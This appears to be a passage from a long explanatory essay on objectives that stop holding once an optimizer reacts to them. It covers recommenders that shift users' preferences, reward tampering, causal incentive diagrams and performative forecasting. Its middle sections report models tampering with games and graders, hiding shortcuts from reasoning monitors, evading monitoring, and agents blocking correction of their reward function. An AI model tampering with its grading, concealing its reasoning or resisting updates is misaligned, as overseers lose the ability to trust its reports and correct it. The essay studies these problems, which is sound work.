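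Carroll and colleagues' proposal allows influence only if every version of the person would find the system at least as good as having no system. This protects every version of Bob, but it leaves the system unable to do anything for him, because the two versions disagree about everything it could show. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. The comparison is encouraging, but a friend usually doesn't earn more when their advice changes what the other person wants.

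### Taking away the incentive

A designer might not have to decide which preferences are right if the system gains nothing from changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a way to remove that gain in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples. A system has a control incentive over preferences if it can raise its reward by changing them.

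A path-specific objective leaves out the reward a system would gain by changing a person's preferences. The designer first picks a default action and estimates how the person's preferences would develop after it. The system then scores each possible action by the reward it would bring if preferences developed that way, whatever the action would really do to them. If Z is the person's preferences, a the action and d the default, the system maximizes U(a, Z(d)) instead of U(a, Z(a)). Changing the person's preferences no longer improves the score, so the system has no incentive to do it.

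Farquhar and colleagues illustrate path-specific objectives with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points, but a person is standing on it, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in for another reason, the agent takes the short path.

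In the recommender example, the planner chose x = θ + 0.2 + 0.02n. The last term appears only because a change in taste raises later engagement. It disappears if the designer makes the planner score each choice as if taste would stay at its present level.

| How a planning recommender scores its choices | Taste after 30 periods | Total engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the gains from changing taste | 1.67 | 40.5 |
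| As if taste will stay where it is now | 0.80 | 37.1 |
| As if taste will stay where it began | 0.39 | 34.6 |

With the second scoring rule, the recommender has no incentive to change taste, but taste still rises from 0.2 to 0.8, as it did with the short-sighted recommender. The change is now only a side effect of showing slightly sensational items. The third rule keeps taste much closer to its starting point, but only by using initial preferences, so it has the same difficulty as that option.

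Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of the path-specific objective in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations tend to cause more, because they show people the same topics again and again.

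Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are already influenced from many directions. The X experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because seven weeks of a feed ranked for engagement changed opinions on several issues. The argument may hold better for party loyalty, which did not change.

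The method also needs a good model of how preferences change, because experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. If the estimate of the default path is wrong, the system will still have no incentive to change preferences, but it may serve preferences that the person doesn't have.

### When the change is learning

People are glad of many changes in their preferences. A student who comes to enjoy difficult books, or a patient who stops wanting to drink, has changed partly because somebody set out to change them. Carroll and colleagues point out that such influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. They imagine Charlie, whose chatbot learned its objective from him while he still approved of his unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot keeps to those preferences, it will encourage the patterns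 it should help him leave behind. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody should want a recommender that tries to keep preferences static.

The same equations can describe either learning or manipulation. If x in the recommender example is the difficulty of a book, the rise in taste from 0.2 to 0.8 describes a beginner becoming an experienced reader, and the rule that kept taste at 0.39 held the reader back. Likewise, if Bob's recommender offers language lessons instead of conspiracy theories, he might hate the first lesson and love the rest, with the same scores. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to determine which behavior is right.

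How the change happened can help to separate the two. Unlike a teacher who explains what a course involves, the chatbot that left out the drawbacks of a harmful choice was manipulating people, whether or not they later enjoyed the result. A designer can forbid lies and omissions without deciding which preferences are best. But this would not have helped much on X, where the selection of posts changed people's views and any harm did not depend on a lie.

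The designer could also ask what people want to become. Someone may dislike language lessons and still want to be a person who enjoys them. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express such a wish, and they suggest adding one by letting people's reward functions assign value to changes from one set of preferences to another. This would allow kinds of learning that the strictest of their eight options would block. But these wishes can change too, and a system rewarded for fulfilling them could earn more reward by encouraging wishes that are easy to fulfill.

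## Agents that can act on the source of their own reward

A recommender that shifts a user's taste still needs the user to engage, but some agents can get a high score more directly by changing the program that calculates their reward or the record that program reads. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call it reward tampering when an agent interferes with how its reward is calculated instead of doing its task. They compare it to a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure center of their own brains. The rats pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep.

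Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe agents that have no incentive to tamper with their reward, however capable they become. This approach removes the incentive rather than making the reward harder to reach. The rules in Kenya and the reward models for chatbots held only up to some level of optimization pressure, so a guarantee that holds at any level would be much stronger.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

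The argument uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal models that include a decision-maker. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines them as graphs with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are what the agent chooses, utility nodes are what it tries to maximize, and chance nodes are all the other variables. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows that variable when it chooses, and any other arrow means that one variable can directly affect another.

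In a simple diagram of a recommender, the posts it shows are the decision, the user's opinions are a chance node and clicks are the utility:

posts → opinions → clicks

posts → clicks

An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if it can change the variable and the change can affect what it maximizes. In a causal diagram, this means that a directed path runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to its utility. A recommender can therefore have an incentive to change users' opinions if its recommendations affect those opinions and the opinions affect its utility.

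The formal definition isolates the part of the effect that passes through the variable. Suppose 100 users give a neutral post 10 clicks, but would give the same post 15 if a polarizing post had already changed their opinions. The 5 extra clicks come entirely from the change in opinions. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if, under every optimal policy, some decision would have this kind of effect through that variable.

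An earlier definition counted every variable the agent would gain from controlling, even those it couldn't control. By that standard, a program that runs a solar farm has an incentive to control the weather. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) argued that this overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behavior, so the path now has to start at the agent's decision.

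For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that no criterion based on the diagram alone can rule out more incentives than this one does. If the diagram has no path, the incentive cannot exist, whatever the size of the effects. A path proves only that the incentive exists for some effect sizes, which may not be the actual ones, since opinions might make no difference to clicks. A proof that an incentive is absent relies on the missing arrows, each of which is a claim of invariance that changing one variable leaves the mechanism of the other unchanged.

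### Scoring the future with today's reward function

The main example of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step, its reward is

diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area

If the agent can also reach the computer that calculates this, its diagram has three paths:

action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward

action → reward function → reward

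action → record of the positions → reward

The designer wants the agent to increase its reward only by doing the intended task. But the agent could also increase it by editing the reward function, if it has access to it, or by falsifying the record used to calculate the reward, for instance by interfering with a camera.

The repair for the second path is to judge future outcomes by today's reward function. Let S(t) be the positions at step t and Θ(t) the reward function in force at that step. An ordinary agent planning at step k maximizes the sum, over all later steps, of

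R(S(t); Θ(t))

It can raise this sum by changing Θ. The repaired agent instead maximizes the sum of

R(S(t); Θ(k))

where Θ(k) is the function in force while it plans. Nothing the agent does later can change what that function was, so the path from its action through a new reward function to its reward is gone.

Suppose the task lasts 20 steps and the goal area starts empty. The agent can have a diamond there from step 5 onward, or it can spend two steps rewriting the reward function so that it gives a reward of 100 per step from step 3, whatever happens. The user plans to change the function at step 10 to reward rocks and penalize diamonds. If that happens, the agent will have a rock in the goal area instead of the diamond from step 13. The agent could block the update, but this would take two steps and delay the diamond until step 7.

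| Plan | Reward received | Today's function, expecting the update | Today's function, ignoring the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the function and stand still | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Block the update, then deliver the diamond | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Deliver the diamond and allow the update | 10 | 0 | 16 |

The ordinary agent rewrites the function. The repaired agent gains nothing by rewriting it, but if it expects the update, it will block it. By today's standard, the update would turn it into an agent that does the wrong thing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues count blocking an update as tampering too. The remaining path is longer:

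action → later reward function → later actions → positions → reward

One proposed solution is an agent that plans as if it will keep optimizing its current reward function after the update. Blocking the update would then only waste two steps, so the agent has no reason to resist correction. However, it will be wrong about its own future and may start projects that it later abandons.

The third path needs a separate fix. If the reward function's only input is a camera image, the current function will give full reward for a rock painted to look like a diamond. The designer can instead have the agent calculate its reward from its own best estimate of where the rocks and diamonds are. If the agent has painted a rock, that estimate will still count it as a rock. A bank can't use this method against forged payslips, because only the applicant knows about the forgery.

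### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds at any level of capability, but only for the paths in the diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues note that a diagram must reflect the environment's full causal structure to identify the incentives correctly. A designer who drew only the first two paths would apply the first repair and find no remaining incentive in the diagram, but would get an agent that paints rocks. A weak agent might never discover the paint, but more capable agents are more likely to find whatever the designer left out. The guarantee is therefore least certain for the most capable agents, where it matters most.

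As with path-specific objectives, removing the incentive to tamper does not prevent accidents. If the agent damages the stored reward function by mistake, the damaged version becomes the current function at the next step, and the agent will optimize it. Ordinary errors in the function also remain. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues exclude these from reward tampering because an agent can exploit them without touching the reward process.

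The other big assumption is that the trained agent optimizes the utility in the diagram. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave aside the possibility that training gives the model some other goal. Companies usually train a language model by reinforcement learning on a grader's scores, rather than writing a planning objective into it. If the model alters the grader while attempting a task, training will use the altered score. To apply the repair, the developer would have to score attempts with a copy of the grader that the model could not reach. Even then, the model might learn to pursue something that was merely correlated with high scores, such as satisfying any check it can see.

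### How often trained models interfere with their grading

Models have done this in tests. Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's environment in 88 percent of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36 percent of 123 runs. The game offered no honest way to win, so these rates probably overstate how often the models would cheat at ordinary work.

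Training itself can teach the habit. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* describes problems that Anthropic found in early 2026. While training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed that the model was writing comments to a "reviewer" on tasks that supposedly had none. It was also piling up caveats, because a reward intended to encourage honesty reinforced them. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to check them, and found that more than 10 percent had some kind of problem. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

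Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that had allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to modify its own reward function and evade monitoring. The company's production models did neither in the same tests. These results are good evidence that rewarding shortcuts in training can lead to tampering, and that repairing faulty environments helps. They do not show how many faulty environments a company can miss before the behavior returns.

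The model's behavior outside these tests complicates the second assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the results, which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published in August 2026. On tasks that had nothing to do with hacking or grading, the model behaved no worse than an ordinary one, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to do things it normally refused by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. An accurate diagram of this model would have to show it maximizing its reward in graded conversations but not in most others.

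Newer models cheat less on the tests that developers report. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon attempted to cheat 0.4 percent of the time and succeeded 0 percent of the time. During coding work with Google's own teams, alerts about serious behavior that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80 percent. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are also far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cheating in such tests can include much more than altering a grader. The rates are encouraging, but even 0.4 percent means 4,000 attempts in a million tasks. If one succeeds during training, the training will make such attempts more common.

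### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Developers can look for shortcuts in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods. It warns that the ability to monitor may be fragile and advises developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

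Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of how a model's written reasoning can become a less reliable sign of whether it is taking shortcuts. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Between the start and end of the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

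If those solution features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the figures imply roughly the following for every 100 initial shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Shortcuts increased, and unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A developer who counted only open mentions would still have seen a modest improvement, and one who counted hacking-related terms would have seen a large one.

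Before the penalty, the reasoning affected the reward only by helping the model reach an answer. The model gained nothing by leaving out a mention of a shortcut, so a mention was a useful sign of one. The penalty made the reward depend directly on the reasoning, so training favored changes in what the model wrote as well as in what it did. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The relation between mentions and shortcuts therefore held when the model was trained on the task, but failed when training also penalized the mentions.

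A small calculation shows when such a penalty would work. Suppose a shortcut is worth g to the model and mentioning it costs p. Taking it silently costs c, because the model plans less well when it can't write its plan down. The model's options are then worth

no shortcut: 0

open shortcut: g − p

silent shortcut: g − c

The penalty stops the shortcut only if p and c are both larger than g. With g = 1 and p = 2, a model that loses 0.3 by staying silent (c = 0.3) will take the shortcut and hide it. Raising p to 20 doesn't change this, because the silent shortcut is still worth 0.7.

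The value of c depends on the task and the model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Google's tests that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but that it performs worse on hard tasks when it defeats monitoring. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning. Hiding a shortcut may therefore be easier for some models than for others.

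Google concludes that developers should not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the run as an example of why the company avoids this. Google also avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal, and encourages other companies to keep reasoning transparent. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a production model, but the comparison run makes it likely that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

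### How far removing the incentive goes

Excluding an agent's reasoning from its reward is a similar fix to evaluating future outcomes with the current reward function. In both cases, the designer removes an arrow from the causal diagram so that the agent gains nothing by spoiling a useful relation. This can preserve a relation that direct optimization would destroy, but it cannot strengthen a weak one.

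Written reasoning was already an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications.

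Reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only a record of the agent's actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. In other tests, the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Whether it helps seems to depend on whether it adds evidence or a plausible excuse for the violation.

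Some training on reasoning may make it easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own output, without using a monitor or labels for bad behavior. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. Google's lesson may therefore be too broad if it rules out every reward for reasoning. The new reward also depends on the reasoning, but it encourages a closer connection between reasoning and output, whereas a penalty on admissions encourages models to leave them out. The new reward may still have weaknesses under stronger optimization pressure, since reasoning can be statistically informative about an output but hard for people to understand.

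A policy of not rewarding or penalizing a model's reasoning also prevents only direct pressure on it. Mowshowitz suggests that indirect pressure may be partly why reasoning is getting harder to monitor even though companies avoid training against their monitors. For example, a model trained to write final answers that look careful and honest might carry the same habits into its reasoning.

Developers' repairs are another indirect route. Google uses its monitors' alerts to find and repair faulty training environments, which is sensible because it removes opportunities to cheat. But if the alerts come mainly from open mentions, the repairs will mostly remove the shortcuts that models mention. Suppose a model uses 100 loopholes but mentions only 89 of them. Once developers have closed those 89, the model mentions none of the shortcuts it still uses, even though nobody has penalized its reasoning.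 To find the last 11, the developers would have to inspect the model's solutions directly.

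## Models that include the agent's response, and whether anything stays fixed

In most of these cases, a relation failed because the people using it hadn't accounted for how others would respond. The obvious repair is to include that response in the model, as the researchers in Kenya did when they measured how hard each phone habit was to fake. Designers can then look for rules, and forecasters for forecasts, that will still be right after people react to them. Economists debated whether such forecasts can exist long before machine learning researchers did.

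### Public forecasts that come true

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could never produce valid economic forecasts. An authoritative forecast changes what people do, which he thought would necessarily make it wrong. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how three scholars answered him in 1954.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, separated private forecasts, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes p. The public forecast is correct if

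R(p) = p

Such a forecast always exists if p and R(p) stay within the same limits and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. If the limits are 0 and 1, the outcome is at or above a forecast of 0 and at or below a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some point as the forecast rises from 0 to 1. Herbert Simon applied this reasoning to election polls in the same year.

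Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters sympathize with whoever is behind. The candidate loses 0.2 points for each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of 60 percent then produces a result of 58 percent, but a forecast of 58.3 percent is accurate.

To find that number, the pollster has to know R, which includes knowing how far people believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If voters react only half as strongly, the correct forecast is 59.1 percent. Palacio-Vera also describes Kurt Rothschild's 1964 study of crop prices, in which prices settle down if the public forecast is perfect but never do if it is slightly wrong. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in richer models of otherwise well-behaved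 economies, a correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

A forecast can also come true only because somebody published it. Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. If nearly everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, it can come true even if the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome had the forecast stayed private. A successful public forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood the situation.

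### Retraining on the model's own effects

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the problem to machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank charges higher interest to people it thinks will default, which makes them more likely to default. D(θ) is the population that results from using a model with parameters θ. The usual practice is to retrain by collecting data from D(θ), fitting a new model, putting it into use and starting again. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

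Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining reaches such a model. It uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε is the most that the population can move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two populations is the average distance that individuals would have to move to turn one into the other.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature the loss has anywhere. A larger γ means that the loss rises more steeply away from the best parameters.
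- The smoothness β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

The simplest case is a bank that forecasts one number, the percentage of borrowers who will default. Suppose the default rate is 10 + sθ when the forecast is θ, because each extra point in the forecast raises interest rates enough to add s points to the default rate. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so the theorem requires s to be below 1. Each new forecast equals the default rate that followed the previous forecast.

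| Round | Forecast if s = 0.5 | Forecast if s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |

With s = 0.5, the forecast settles at 20 percent and keeps coming true, although half of those defaults happen only because the bank expects them. With s = 1.2, each forecast causes more defaults than it predicts, and the forecasts rise until almost everybody defaults or the bank stops lending.

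The other conditions matter too. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail at any sensitivity above zero, because a slight change in the data can move the best parameters from one extreme to the other. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. Suppose a firm forecasts the yearly percentage change in a price, and traders react against the forecast so strongly that s = −1.2. If the firm retrains on only the latest data, its forecasts are 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.9, and the swings keep widening. If it pools the data from the last two rounds, the forecasts settle at about 4.5. Pooling does not help the bank with s = 1.2, whose forecasts still grow without limit.

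### Why a correct forecast can be a bad choice

A stable model can still be a poor one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. They also distinguish learning, which lowers a model's error by fitting the present population better, from steering, which lowers it by moving the population to a state that is easier to predict.

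The bank with s = 0.5 could reduce its error by steering the default rate. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the correct forecast of 20 percent has an average squared error of 0.16. If the bank forecasts 0 instead, interest rates fall, 10 percent of borrowers default and the error is only 0.10. This forecast is 10 percentage points too low, but its error is smaller because more borrowers repay. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the same problem in AI systems that make forecasts. Such a system can improve its score both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable, so the highest score may go to a forecast that doesn't come true.

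Most people would welcome steering that reduces defaults, but a forecaster who ignores steering can do very badly. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as forecast, for example on 30 percent of the occasions when the forecast is 30 percent. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently when the forecasts affect outcomes but not the features used to make them. R doesn't have to be continuous, provided the forecaster may sometimes choose between forecasts at random. But he also proved that a calibrated forecaster can have the largest error possible.

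In his example, an event has a probability of p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. The event could be the failure of a bank whose depositors follow the forecast closely. No single forecast is correct, since the true probability is always 0.01 away. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, because the errors cancel. But this forecaster's average squared error is about 0.25, the most any forecaster could have here. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would give an average squared error of only 0.01.

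Perdomo's example concerns accuracy, not what is good for people. If the forecast is 0, the bank fails 1 percent of the time, and if the forecast is 1, it fails 99 percent of the time. Both forecasts have the same squared error. The designer could use a loss that also penalizes bank failures, and Perdomo notes that losses can reward particular outcomes. But someone then has to decide which outcomes to reward, so the designer again faces the problem of finding an objective that stays valid.

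### Forecasts that depend on the response

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by saying what will happen after each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example based on Covid-19. Suppose the government orders social distancing whenever the published probability of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents one. No forecast is then correct, because any forecast above one half prevents the outbreak and any other forecast allows it. But the forecaster can say that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it, which stays true whatever the government does in response.

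Boeken and colleagues worked out when this is possible for a forecaster who knows only the causal diagram. A correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the response separates the forecast from the outcome. In most cases, this means that the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and that no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the forecaster has to condition on their behavior as well as the government's decision. There is a hidden factor if ministers also read hospital reports that the forecaster can't see. An order to keep apart after a mild forecast then suggests that those reports were alarming, so the chance of an outbreak given the order depends on what the forecast was.

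The condition guarantees a correct forecast, but it doesn't ensure that the forecaster will report it honestly. Suppose a ministry must choose between plan A, which has a 60 percent chance of success, and plan B, which has a 5 percent chance. It picks the plan with the better forecast and later scores the forecaster by squared error on that plan alone. An honest forecaster can expect an error of 0.24, because the ministry picks plan A, whose result is hard to predict. A forecaster who falsely says that plan A can't succeed can expect an error of about 0.05, because the ministry picks plan B, which nearly always fails. Since the ministry never tries plan A, it can't check the false forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail when forecasts affect outcomes. One of their fixes bases part of the forecaster's reward on how well things turn out for the decision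 maker, so lying about plan A would reduce that reward.

Conditional forecasts work well when there are few possible responses and everybody can see which one happened. They are less useful against an optimizer, which may respond in a way nobody thought to list.

### What a response model takes as given

A designer who can't list the agent's responses has to model them. In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, deploying a predictive model may change the population, but the map D from deployed models to populations must stay fixed, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same population. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe this as a population without memory, which reacts to every model as if it were the first.

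The X experiment shows how that can fail, since people kept following accounts they found through the algorithm after it was turned off. Kehrenberg and colleagues also cover versions of the framework with memory, where the next population depends on both the current one and the model. As with Haavelmo's remedy for shifting demand, adding memory makes the relation more stable only if the rule that determines the next population stays fixed.

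Past data can also make it impossible to learn how people respond to predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) considers the case where people's features fully determine the predictions. If a bank always gives people with low incomes a high predicted risk and therefore a high interest rate, its records can't show whether the income or the rate caused their defaults. The bank could separate the two effects by adding some randomness to its predictions or by using only a few risk grades. With grades, two people with almost the same income can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and pay different rates.

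*Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) studies response models like the one in Kenya, where people weigh the benefit of changing their features against the cost. It shows that a mistake about the cost can make the resulting error arbitrarily large. In a one-feature version of the paper's example, where the feature's true effect is 1, a designer who thinks faking is ten times as costly as it is will give the feature a weight of about 0.59. Excluding random noise, the error is then about 12 times what it would be if the designer had ignored the feature.

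Bracale and colleagues also explain why no finite number of trials can reveal the costs in full. A person's response to a rule gives information about the cost only at the point they moved to. Even unlimited data about ten rules would leave the cost of every other move unknown. They therefore assume that the costs belong to a particular family of functions that includes the quadratic cost used in Kenya. This makes the problem solvable, but it is another assumption that something stays fixed.

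### The argument that no level is safe

These difficulties suggest a general argument against relying on any response model:

1. Every response model treats something as fixed, such as people's costs, the actions open to them or the way they form expectations.
2. A capable agent may be able to change those fixed parts, and may gain by doing so.
3. After such a change, the model may predict the response wrongly, and an objective that relies on it may stop being valid.
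4. Anyone who adds the change to the model gets a larger response model, which also treats something as fixed.
5. Therefore, no level of modeling is safe.

Macroeconomists took several of these steps. They first relied on fitted coefficients, then modeled tastes and technology, and later modeled the government's own choices. Even the parameters for tastes and technology sometimes drifted.

The argument is sound if "safe" means certain to hold against every possible agent. We can't tell from a model alone whether its fixed parts will stay fixed, just as we can't tell from an equation's form whether it is structural. But the argument doesn't show that every model will fail, because an agent that might change something may turn out to be unable or unwilling to. Each repair can also be worth making, because the larger model can cover more changes than the one it replaces.

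An endless series of reactions can have a limited effect, too. With s = 0.5, the bank's first forecast adds 10 points, the reaction to it adds 5, the next adds 2.5, and the whole series adds up to 20. Changes at deeper levels of a response model might also matter less and less. But that depends on s, which is one of the model's fixed parts. In general, the forecast settles at 10/(1 − s):

| s | Default rate at which the forecast settles (%) |
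|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |

Raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the default rate only from 20 to 25 percent, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 does much more harm. A small change in a deep part of the model can therefore have a large effect if the system is already close to the point where reactions stop fading.

### Laws, costs and incentives

One reply to the argument is that physical laws do not change. No optimizer, however capable, can alter the laws of friction, so a model that ultimately rests on physics has a foundation that stays fixed. This is probably true, and it limits what an optimizer can do. For example, a person can make only as many calls as time allows, and a computer can't run without energy.

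But people rarely state their objectives in physical terms. A bank wants borrowers to repay, and repayment depends on contracts, currencies and courts as well as on the movement of matter. A useful answer or a fair decision is even harder to describe physically. Somebody has to connect the physical facts to what people want, and an optimizer may be able to change that connection without breaking any law of nature, as when an agent paints a rock to look like a diamond. The reply works best for goals that are nearly physical already, such as keeping a tank below a certain temperature, though even then the agent might cool the thermometer instead of the tank.

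A more promising approach is to rely on change being difficult or expensive. If changing a fixed part of the model takes more effort or money than the change is worth to anybody, a sensible agent will leave it alone. The robust rules in Kenya did well partly because the rewards were small. For the same reason, a model can be good enough for ordinary use without being safe against everyone.

However, the response model also includes costs, which can fall or be shared. Suppose it costs $1 million to develop a tool that fakes phone habits, and each borrower who uses it gains $500. No borrower would pay for it alone, but a seller with more than 2,000 customers could make a profit. A bank that compares the cost with one borrower's gain will wrongly conclude that its scoring rule is safe. It would need to compare the cost with the total gain of everyone who might use the tool.

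A designer might instead remove the agent's incentive to change the fixed parts, as path-specific objectives do for people's preferences. If the assumptions behind such methods hold, the agent's capability doesn't matter. But the methods apply only to agents whose objectives somebody can choose, such as a bank's own software, and not to the people who apply to the bank for loans.

### When people should change

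The last reply is that some changes serve the objective. Applicants who earn more to meet a bank's rule become better borrowers, and under the right assumptions a rule based on causes then makes no mistakes. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate, so that schools can give them extra help. If the help works, some predictions turn out wrong, which is what the schools want, so requiring that nothing change would defeat the system's purpose.

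But the designer then needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Suppose the schools judge their program by the graduation rate. They can raise the rate by teaching weak students better or by making graduation easier. A higher rate is a good sign only if a diploma requires as much as before. The standard for judging changes is therefore another part of the model that must stay fixed, or at least change only for good reasons.

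The philosopher Ian Hacking gave a reason to expect such standards to change. In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), he argued that classifying people, unlike classifying quarks, can change them, because they or those around them learn of the classification and act differently. Experts' knowledge of the group then goes out of date, and revising it can change people again.

Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality. In *Making Up People* (2006), he writes that psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, and that patients at first had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities had become part of what doctors looked for. We can't tell from this history how much the patients had changed and how much doctors had begun to see or encourage something new. In either case, a model fitted to patients from 1970 would have described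 patients from 1980 badly.

A borrower who games a model by faking phone calls changes an input, but not what it means to repay a loan. When a diagnosis loops, the meaning of the outcome can change as well. D(θ) gives the probability of every combination of features and outcomes, so it can describe changes in how many people have a disorder, but not changes in what doctors count as having it. Looping does not always make a category unstable, since schools, clinics and insurers may keep a group much the same by treating everyone in it alike. But that stability depends on the institutions, which can also change.

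### Policymakers inside the model

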